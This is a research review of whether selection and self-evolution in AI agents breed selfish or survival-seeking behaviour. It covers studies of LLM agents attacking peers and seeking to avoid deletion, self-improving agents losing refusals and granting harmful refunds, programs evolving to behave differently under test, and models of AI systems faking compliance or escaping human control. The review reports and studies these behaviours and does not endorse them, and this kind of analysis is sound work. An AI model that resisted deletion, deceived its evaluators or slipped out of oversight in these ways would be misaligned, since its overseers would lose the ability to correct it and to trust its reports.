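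A change that lowered an agent's score but helped it stay in the archive or have more descendants would be evidence of survival-seeking. Zhang and colleagues report no such change. Hidden evaluations make cheating harder, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite only after it passes a hidden evaluation.

### When an agent changes without being copied

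Researchers often call agents "self-evolving" when they only learn from their own past results. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) studied how such learning can undo earlier training. The agents' prompts contained a record of their previous actions and rewards. The experiments did not copy or delete any agents, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

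In the first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2 units, or by using a coding tool, which cost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, compared with about 42 percentage points on an easy one.

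Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B. One was the original model, and they had trained the other two to use the tool, one with GRPO and one with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They showed each model more and more easy problems and then tested it on hard ones:

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
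| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

This made the agents worse off on hard problems by Han and colleagues' own payoffs, though they describe it as a shift towards self-interested strategies. The GRPO model's expected payoff fell from about 2.47 units per hard problem to 1.97, because it lost more from wrong answers than it saved on the tool. The other three models' payoffs also fell. The agents appear to have applied a habit that worked on easy problems to hard ones.

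A second experiment studied imitation. Eight agents running Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The capital of those who stayed out didn't change. After every round, all the agents saw the others' choices and their outcomes.

When success required four colluders, the original model chose to collude 76.8% of the time in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training. Over three rounds, collusion increased when two or four colluders were enough. When six or all eight were needed, early failures discouraged it, often until almost no one colluded. The game had only seven versions, and the first-round percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56, so each may be based on only 56 choices.

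Training held up better in a third experiment, where two groups of agents bargained over a number that one group wanted to raise and the other wanted to lower. The original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that did not serve their own group, while the DPO-trained model did so at a consistently low rate.

In the mathematics task, one agent changes in response to its own history, while in the collusion game, agents change by imitating one another. Neither process is selection among agents, because every agent has exactly one successor, itself, which makes the selection term of the Price equation zero. Colluders gain capital, but having more capital doesn't cause them to be copied or protect them from deletion.

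Collusion spreads when other agents see that it is rewarded, so one could instead treat the behaviours as the population. But a behaviour can spread this way without helping any agent persist.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. The researchers studied agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow, and found problems in all four cases. Most of these changes involved no differential copying.

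In the experiments on models, further training on self-generated problems made every model less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Agents that made their own software tools created or reused them unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases.

Memory could have a large effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it solved ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and added the lessons to its prompt, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat these memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

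In another test, the researchers simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. In a broader set of cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models with such memories often chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories, so the memories clearly caused these choices, without any agent having to outcompete another.

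The workflow experiment is the most similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine. A program called AFlow generated and tested variations of a coding workflow for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that performed best on ordinary coding tasks. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% with the original workflow to 5.6% with the selected one. The selected workflow made three attempts at each request and sometimes chose a more complete answer that was also more harmful.

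In AFlow, selection for coding performance may have spread a harmful trait along with a useful one, because the same step that improved ordinary answers could also make harmful ones more complete. But Shao and colleagues compared only the first and best workflows. Measuring refusals in the variants that AFlow rejected would show whether selection caused the decline or most workflow changes had the same effect.

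## Has survival-seeking behaviour evolved in software and robots?

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds evolving systems in software and hardware, have bred programs that run their neighbours' code to reproduce, and robots that return to a charger before their batteries run out. Both behaviours evolved through selection and help an individual persist or multiply. The programs multiplied by copying themselves, without anyone scoring them, whereas the experimenters selected robots by their scores on a formula they had written. Population-based training (PBT) also copies agents by score, so the robot experiments are the closer comparison. The self-copying programs are better evidence of what selection favours when nobody sets a criterion.

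### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that earlier simulations copied whichever programs met the designer's criteria, so the programs could not "invent their own fitness functions". He therefore had the programs in Tierra copy themselves.

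Each organism is a program in a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the ancestor, which has 80 instructions and does nothing except reproduce:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and calculates its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It gives up control of the block, which becomes a new organism with its own processor. The parent then returns to step 2.

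Copying errors supply the variation, at a rate of about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. An organism can't write over another's memory, but it can read and run the code there. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine Ray called the reaper starts deleting organisms from the top of a queue. Newborn organisms join at the bottom. Errors move an organism up the queue, and carrying out certain difficult instructions correctly moves it down, so an organism can delay its deletion somewhat by making few errors. Ray ran all this on a simulated computer partly so that the evolving code could not become a virus on real machines.

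Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One arises when a single flipped bit makes an organism read a marker in the middle of its code as the one at its end. The organism then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they search for the routine near a complete organism, they find its version and run it to copy themselves. The parasite doesn't damage its host directly, but it competes with the host for memory and has little more than half as much code to copy.

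Some organisms with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and new parasites evolved that got around it. Hyper-parasites also evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyper-parasites, which drove the parasites to extinction. The closely related organisms that remained evolved to cooperate and could replicate only in groups. Cheaters later invaded these groups.

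Ray designed none of these strategies, so Tierra is good evidence that selection for copying can produce exploitation and defence. It is weaker evidence that such selection produces a drive to stay alive. The 45-instruction parasite gained its advantage by using less processor time to reproduce, and when the memory first filled up, organisms generally reproduced only once before the reaper deleted them. Programs this small also had no way to represent their own survival, so they were self-interested only in the sense that their behaviour helped them reproduce.

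### Creatures that inherited their goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, came closer to modelling a drive. They asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, carnivores, trees and walls, and each had two small neural networks. The action network chose the creature's moves, starting from inherited weights that learning could change. The evaluation network turned what the creature sensed into a single number rating its situation. Creatures also inherited this network, but learning never changed it.

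After each move, the creature compared its new evaluation with the previous one:

r = E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1}),

where x_t is what it senses at time t and E is the output of its evaluation network. If r was positive, learning made the move more likely in similar situations, and if r was negative, less likely. Suppose a creature's evaluation is 0.4 when a plant is a few steps away and 0.6 when the plant is next to it. A step towards the plant gives r = 0.2, so the creature learns to approach plants. A creature with the opposite evaluation would learn just as readily to avoid them, and would probably starve before it reproduced.

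Selection can therefore shape what these creatures learn to pursue as well as what they do. No experimenter tells them that food is good, so the evaluation network is a clear model of Heylighen's inner stand-ins for natural selection. It is also less restricted than the internal rewards of DeepMind's Quake III agents, which evolved to win a game.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They also ran one successful population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

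They gave few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their world. The new version ran 4,000 trials for each type of creature and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps if the population was still alive:

| Type of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations alive at the end |
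|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed network | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The combination again did best, but it lasted only about 60 steps longer than learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than wandering at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow too few generations for selection to have much effect. Learning also helped creatures whose evaluations had not been shaped by selection, which makes it harder to attribute the combination's success to evolved goals. The type of controller mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, creatures that learned but did not evolve outlasted the evolving neural ones by 74 steps on average.

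### Self-copying from random bytes

Ray's ancestor program could already reproduce. *Computational Life* (2024) started with random programs instead, and self-copying programs arose without a designed ancestor. One of these appeared on a two-dimensional grid and quickly took over all of it. Its descendants later diverged into several competing types.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a task to this kind of experiment. They filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate. In every round, the system tested each program on three inputs. A program that passed had a 100% chance of interacting with another program, minus a small penalty for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. To make two programs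 interact, the system joined their bytes, ran the result, and split it into two programs for the next round.

A program multiplied only if its own code copied its bytes over its partner's during an interaction, because the system never copied programs itself. Solving the task gave a program more opportunities to reproduce, but a program that solved its polynomial and could not copy itself was soon overwritten by one that could.

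The first replicators to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for the task, and the number of polynomials the population could solve fell as these replicators spread. Later a more compact type took over. It used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of its bytes free for the task, and the number of solutions rose again. The compact type also took over when the researchers removed the link between the task and interaction, because it withstood mutations better, but it took longer.

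For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system did the copying, as it does in PBT. Programs no longer needed copying code, and the population solved more of the hard polynomials.

### Behaving differently under test

The penalty for running time had a side effect. After passing its test, a program interacted with probability

p = 1 − 0.3 k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it ran during the test. One that used 100 instructions had a 94% chance of interacting, compared with 71% for one that used 500. Programs therefore evolved to halt as soon as they had the right answer. But halting early during an interaction could stop a program before it had copied itself.

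In a minority of runs, programs evolved that got around this. The system placed the test input in a part of the simulated processor called register D, so D held a non-zero number in 15 out of 16 tests, but it always held zero during interactions. Some programs halted early only if D was not zero, which saved time in the test and left them free to copy themselves afterwards.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a related case in Avida, a system in which self-copying programs earn extra processor time by solving tasks. Selection against programs that copied themselves quickly favoured those that behaved differently when tested.

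The programs in the soup could evolve to behave differently in the test without any concept of being tested, because the test was detectably different from their usual conditions and behaving differently in it gave them more opportunities to reproduce. Cicala and colleagues also found that this conditional halting became more common as they raised the penalty.

### Robots that recharge

In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) review experiments, many from their own laboratories, with small wheeled robots. Each robot had a genome that set the strengths of the connections in a simple neural network. The experimenters started with random genomes, gave each robot an explicit score on a task, and used a genetic algorithm to breed the highest scorers.

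In one experiment, each of 100 robots had a simulated battery that lasted 50 cycles of sensing and moving, while each trial lasted 150 cycles. A black patch in one corner recharged the battery immediately. The score rewarded fast wheels and distance from the walls, and did not include the battery or the charger. After 200 generations, the best robots explored the arena widely and returned to the patch when they had about 10% of their charge left. They stayed only long enough to turn round, because the patch was close to the walls and time spent there added very little to the score.

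This is the clearest case in these experiments of self-maintenance evolving when the score rewarded something else. A robot with an empty battery stopped earning points, so robots that recharged left more offspring. Their behaviour resembles hunger and is a weak form of evolved self-interest. However, it kept a robot running only within a trial and, as with the Quake III agents, affected its chance of being copied only through the score.

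Experimenters can also make survival the score. In a contest between predator and prey robots, the prey's score was proportional to how long it avoided capture. The prey evolved to flee at high speed, then to wait and back away from an approaching predator. The predators evolved countermeasures, including lying in wait against a wall, and neither side settled on a lasting strategy. Because the experimenters rewarded avoiding capture directly, the result provides little evidence about whether selection for other tasks produces a drive to survive.

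### When robots help one another

Floreano and Keller's experiments on cooperation show that the same kind of score can produce selfish or altruistic robots, depending on which robots share a group and which ones the experimenters select. Groups of ten robots pushed tokens towards a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn one point. Pushing a large token took at least two robots but earned every member of the group one point. The experimenters used 100 groups and scored each robot individually.

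When all the tokens were large, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 repetitions. When there were also small tokens, unrelated robots specialised in pushing the small ones. Groups of clones, in which all ten robots had the same genome, mainly pushed the large ones, even though this lowered the individual scores of the robots that pushed them.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two robots can each push a small token, or spend k times as long pushing a large one together. In the time it takes to push a small token, each robot earns 1 point from small tokens or 1/k from large ones. If the robots are unrelated, points for the rest of the group don't help their own genomes, so small tokens are better when k is more than 1. In a group of clones, every point helps the same genome. The pair then earns that genome 2 points from small tokens or 10/k from large ones, so large tokens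 are better when k is less than 5.

Signalling followed the same pattern in another experiment, where robots could use light to reveal where food was. This attracted competitors and left the signaller with less food. Related robots readily evolved to signal, but unrelated robots never did when the experimenters selected them individually. If the experimenters instead copied whole groups according to their combined scores, a signal that raised the group's total could spread even among unrelated members, because a robot would no longer gain by outdoing its neighbours. Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied the opposite behaviour in a 2009 paper on how robots with conflicting interests evolve to suppress information. Withholding a signal is related to deception but milder, since it keeps useful information from others without directly misleading them.

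Altruism among clones is still a kind of self-interest, because a robot that gives up points for its clones helps its own genome spread. Copying whole networks in populations of AI agents also creates clones. If copies of one agent worked together and competed with other lineages, selection could favour agents that sacrificed their own scores for their copies. This pressure would weaken once one lineage had taken over, as one did in the PBT populations that Jaderberg and colleagues traced, because groups would then have fewer inherited differences between them.

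### Survival as an assigned goal

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave three agents the goal of staying alive in a text adventure written by a language model. They trained one agent by neuroevolution, using NEAT, and another by stochastic variational inference, a gradient-based method for fitting probabilistic models. The third was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They then scored how ethical the agents' choices were. As the game became more dangerous, the agents chose unethical actions to survive.

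This evidence concerns what may happen when an agent already aims to survive. It doesn't show that evolution creates that aim, because Waldner and Miikkulainen gave it to all three agents. It also doesn't show that selection makes agents more ruthless than gradient descent does, because the two researchers describe the trade-off for the agents as a group.

### Language models that avoid deletion without having evolved to

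Language models sometimes protect themselves even when their instructions don't tell them to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight commercial models in a simulated world where agents lost energy at every step and died when they ran out. The instructions described the world and the available actions, which included sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents to take their energy, but did not tell the agents to survive.

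In one test by Masumori and Ikegami, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages and their reported spread are consistent with only six trials per condition, so the differences between models are uncertain.

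In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time on both routes. Refusing to cross the poison isn't clear evidence that an agent was trying to survive, because an agent that dies on the way also fails to fetch the treasure.

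Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from human writing. When they presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate of attack fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. This fits their explanation, because a model that had learned from that writing how characters act in different kinds of scene could well react this way. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either description.

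The agents also reproduced without being told to. With plenty of food, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps. But they all ran the same model, so selection could not change the model's dispositions, as was also the case in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

A larger simulation produced similar behaviour in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the startup Emergence ran seven identical simulated worlds for 16 days with agents based on models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its researchers then introduced disruptions, including phishing attacks and false information. Agents voted to "kill" a peer, and when they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. These are the company's own findings. The agents were general-purpose chatbots, and no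 one had bred them to avoid deletion.

If models that have never been through a breeding experiment already look for ways to avoid deletion, finding the same behaviour in models after such an experiment is not evidence that selection caused it. The behaviour could come from human writing, from a goal that the agent couldn't reach if it were shut down, or from the agent's role in the simulation.

### A control for selection

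To show that selection was responsible, researchers would have to breed two sets of populations from the same model. They would first measure how often the model resisted deletion, then make many varied copies of it. In one set, they would copy the agents that lasted longest or scored highest. In the other, they would choose parents at random but keep the number of copies, the mutations and the further training the same. They would measure resistance in every generation with a separate test, and would not use the results to choose parents.

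When parents are chosen at random, the expected selection term in the Price equation is zero, so any consistent rise in resistance must come from training or mutation. Suppose resistance starts at 30% and reaches 60% in the selected populations and 55% in those with random parents. Selection would then account for about 5 points of the 30-point rise. The experiment would need many populations of each kind, because drift could produce a difference of that size between any two.

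To test why resistance had spread, researchers could run more populations in which they again copy the highest scorers, but prevent an agent's resistance from affecting its score or its deletion. If resistance rose as much as before, it was probably copied along with traits that raised the score. If it rose only when resisting could keep an agent in the population, selection for survival would be the better explanation.

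## Does human control over copying prevent selfish traits from evolving?

Human control over copying keeps selfish traits from spreading only if the people in control can detect those traits and select against them. Since 2023, people have mainly disagreed about how reliably humans can do this and how long they will stay in control. Most of the debate concerns AI development as a whole, where companies choose which models to keep and build on. The debate is also relevant to population-based training (PBT), where an engineer's script does all the copying.

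### Competition among developers

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will make AI systems selfish in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich present it in *The Selfish Machine*, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and some of their features get copied more than others.
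2. Natural selection typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour.
3. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass humans in every kind of thinking.
4. The AI systems that spread will therefore tend to be selfish and to seek dominance.

Hendrycks's argument that selection favors selfish traits applies even if humans do all the copying. Corporations and governments adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects the most effective agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. A company that rejected such an agent would fall behind one that used it. He also expects competition to push companies to hand more decisions to AI systems they understand less well.

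Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich think his argument goes wrong at this step.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the conditions for selection, but point out that these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In their view, Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that AI systems undergo selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, which nobody guides.

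Boudry and Friederich rely on a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions measure how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One is the accuracy of copying, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. AI development differs from the textbook case partly because companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and because engineers often make large changes at once. The dimension they consider most important is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially by choosing which variants survive.

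Dogs are their main example. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This is real selection, and it has favoured the opposite of selfishness.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, GPT-4 was domesticated, because it did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. A genetic algorithm in a contained environment is also domesticated, since humans decide whether to launch, change or stop it. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI weapons.

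Competing breeders might still get results that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that commercial aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades of competition. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators enforced standards, and airlines that neglected safety suffered for it. For example, the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

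These examples show that competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI because a plane crash is hard to miss, while customers can punish a model for selfishness only if they notice it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are more opaque than aircraft or reactors, but answer that animal and plant breeders also worked for most of history without understanding heredity. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but breeders' ignorance did not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

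A selfish agent that understood how humans select agents might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree, but object that this assumes the selfishness the argument is supposed to explain. For evolution to be responsible, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

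Their objection works against scenarios that begin with a scheming agent, but deception can also evolve without a motive. Cicala and colleagues' self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when tested, although they had no aims to hide. However, this helped the programs because they could copy themselves outside the test, which PBT agents cannot do.

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, they could evolve a drive for self-preservation and dominance. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection.

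### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that breeding AI could fail even if humans start out in control. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criterion of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favors whatever can persist and spread.

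Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* acknowledges that keeping a breeder's control over AI makes catastrophe less likely. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives one reason to doubt that we can rely on this control by comparing AI with livestock. Farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect humans' ability to control their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for instance, is no better at opening gates. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which may also make it better at deceiving people and escaping control.

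Whether breeding weakens control depends on how closely ability and evasion are related, and on how well the breeder can detect evasion. The Price equation shows how these factors trade off. Suppose agents vary in ability and in their tendency to evade control, and the correlation between the two is ρ. The breeder has a test for evasion, and its results have a correlation of q with the real tendency. If all three measures have a standard deviation of 1, and an agent's number of copies rises linearly with

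a × ability − b × test result,

then the covariance between copying and evasion is proportional to

aρ − bq.

Selection therefore makes evasion less common if bq is greater than aρ. For example, if ability counts twice as much as the test and ρ is 0.3, q must be above 0.6. For milk yield, ρ is presumably close to zero, so even a poor test is enough. Without a test, evasion increases whenever ρ is positive. More capable agents may also be better at recognising the test, in which case q would fall as ability rose.

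Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help escape it. Antibiotics, for example, select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

The antibiotic analogy best fits AI systems that can already copy themselves. Bacteria multiply on their own, so those that survive the drug can take over. In PBT, only the script copies agents. If no agent can affect the script even slightly, selection has no partial ability to escape control that it could improve.

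Boudry notes in Quillette that both sides think the debate about AI risk has focused too much on human-level intelligence. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry responded in PNAS with a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it is. He also suggested that deception in AI systems emerges from training rather than evolution.

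In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them "phenotypically", by outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 attempts, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If users then run the agent ten million times, they can expect about 100 failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse.

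They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. This argument supports acting under uncertainty but provides no evidence that human breeders will fail.

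Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think that regulators need a way to measure it. They propose checking an AI system and its surrounding software for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
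- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks or sales.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud services or a robot.

Standard PBT has heritable weights, variation and selection, but its agents can't replicate by themselves, and agents trained in a closed simulation have no access to the outside world. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's lineage and to satisfy conditions before release, including a ban on unsupervised self-deployment and tests that the system accepts being shut down. They call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers for how much heritability or selection would be too much.

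### When AI systems design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a breeder scenario in which humans control only part of the process. Each AI program designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give its descendants. The amount of program m in the next generation is

y_m(t + 1) = Σ Q_mn f_n y_n(t),

where y_n(t) is the current amount of program n, f_n is the fitness that humans assign to it, Q_mn is the probability that it designs program m, and the sum runs over all programs n. Humans set f but have no control over Q. Harris assumes that evolution never returns to an earlier program, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

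Fitness need not increase in this model. If each program can produce only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, humans have no better program to choose.

As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

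Fitness converges to the highest reachable value under the further assumptions that it has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which roughly means starting a line of descendants just like itself.

Even then, humans get what they want only if fitness measures it. If an AI system can add to the fitness it earns through real capability by deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both capability and deception. For example, an agent worth 10 points to its users that gains 3 more by deception beats an honest agent worth 12. The deceptive agent doesn't need a selfish motive, so the result avoids the circularity that Boudry and Friederich object to. Harris also finds that if there is no limit to how harmful a program can be, catastrophes remain possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

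Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective tasks rather than human judgement could reduce the risk of deception. But objective checks can have weaknesses too, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments one lineage earned a perfect score by defeating an automatic check. Harris's model assumes that AI systems don't communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what humans do, so it leaves out some ways they might escape a breeder's control.

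### When humans reward helpful lineages

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help humans even though helping reduces their own growth. Their model divides AI into lineages of many instances that share weights and infrastructure. Each instance either gives up a fraction c of its resources to serve humans or uses all its resources to replicate itself. Lineages differ in f, the heritable share of instances that help.

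In each generation, a lineage has probability p of suffering a shock, such as a failure of the shared weights, that hits all its instances. Humans then restore helpful instances with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately humans target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself.

Consider a lineage that can't restore itself and humans who target perfectly. If none of its instances help, the lineage grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock wipes it out. Over many generations, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from a constant, this is

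p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf).

A lineage's total growth is the sum of its growth after shocks and its growth in normal generations. This sum is highest when the fraction of instances that help, f, equals p/c, where p is the chance of a shock in each generation and c is the share of an instance's resources that helping uses. If p is greater than c, the sum is highest when every instance helps. If shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of the instances help. Helping insures the lineage against shocks, so selection favours more of it when shocks are more common or helping uses fewer resources.

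Inaccurate targeting weakens this incentive because selfish instances get restored without paying the cost. The favoured share of helpful instances becomes

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. In the example, it falls from 20% with perfect targeting to about 15% at an accuracy of 95% and 8% at 90%. Below about 85.5%, selection favours no help at all, even though the lineage still depends on humans to survive shocks. Humans can also reward helpful instances in normal times. If the extra reward for helping covers its cost, after allowing for targeting errors, selection favours lineages that always help.

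Accurate targeting doesn't preserve helpful behaviour if AI systems can do without human help. With the same numbers, selection eliminates it once a lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, even with perfect targeting. Lineages can evolve towards this point if investing in self-repair is more productive than helping humans. Humans may also stop targeting their help, because targeting takes effort and people who make no effort may share the benefits.

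Lo and Zhao also model humans who directly reduce the replication of instances that they judge to be selfish. In their example, evaluators misjudge selfish and compliant instances 10% of the time. Compliance costs 10% of an instance's growth, faking it costs 15%, and escaping human control costs 20%. The resulting growth, as a share of the maximum, is:

| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Faking compliance | Escaping |
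|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties put compliance at a disadvantage because evaluators sometimes penalize compliant instances by mistake but never penalize those that fake or escape. With perfect evaluation, compliance would outgrow faking and escape at any penalty because it is less of a burden than either.

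Compliance may also fade after control ends. Suppose that helping reduces reproduction by 5% per generation, humans offer no targeted support, shocks are rare, and AI systems go through 50 generations for each human one. Within one human generation, a lineage that always helps would shrink to about 8% of its initial size relative to a selfish one.

Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the quantities they depend on are hard to estimate. In their model, alignment refers only to behaviour, not motives.

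### What the positions imply for PBT

PBT meets Hendrycks's first premise more clearly than the market does, because each copy receives all its weights from one parent. His premise that selection typically produces selfishness applies less well to PBT, because organisms evolved while reproducing on their own and competing for resources, whereas a PBT agent is copied only if it scores well. Commercial competition could still push companies to choose PBT scores that reward results and ignore how agents achieve them.

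The domestication argument fits PBT insofar as humans control the copying. However, the engineer chooses the score in advance, and the script then copies agents based on that score alone. A dog breeder who sees a fast puppy bite someone can decide not to breed from it, whereas a script that scored only speed would still select it. To get the protection that domestication offers, the engineer has to include docility in the score or inspect agents before the script copies them.

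Rare failures are especially hard to select against in PBT. In the game experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, an agent's score was its average reward over the last ten episodes. An agent that does something disastrous once in 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of not doing it in those ten. If that agent otherwise performs best, its descendants can replace the rest of the population, leaving every agent with the same fault.

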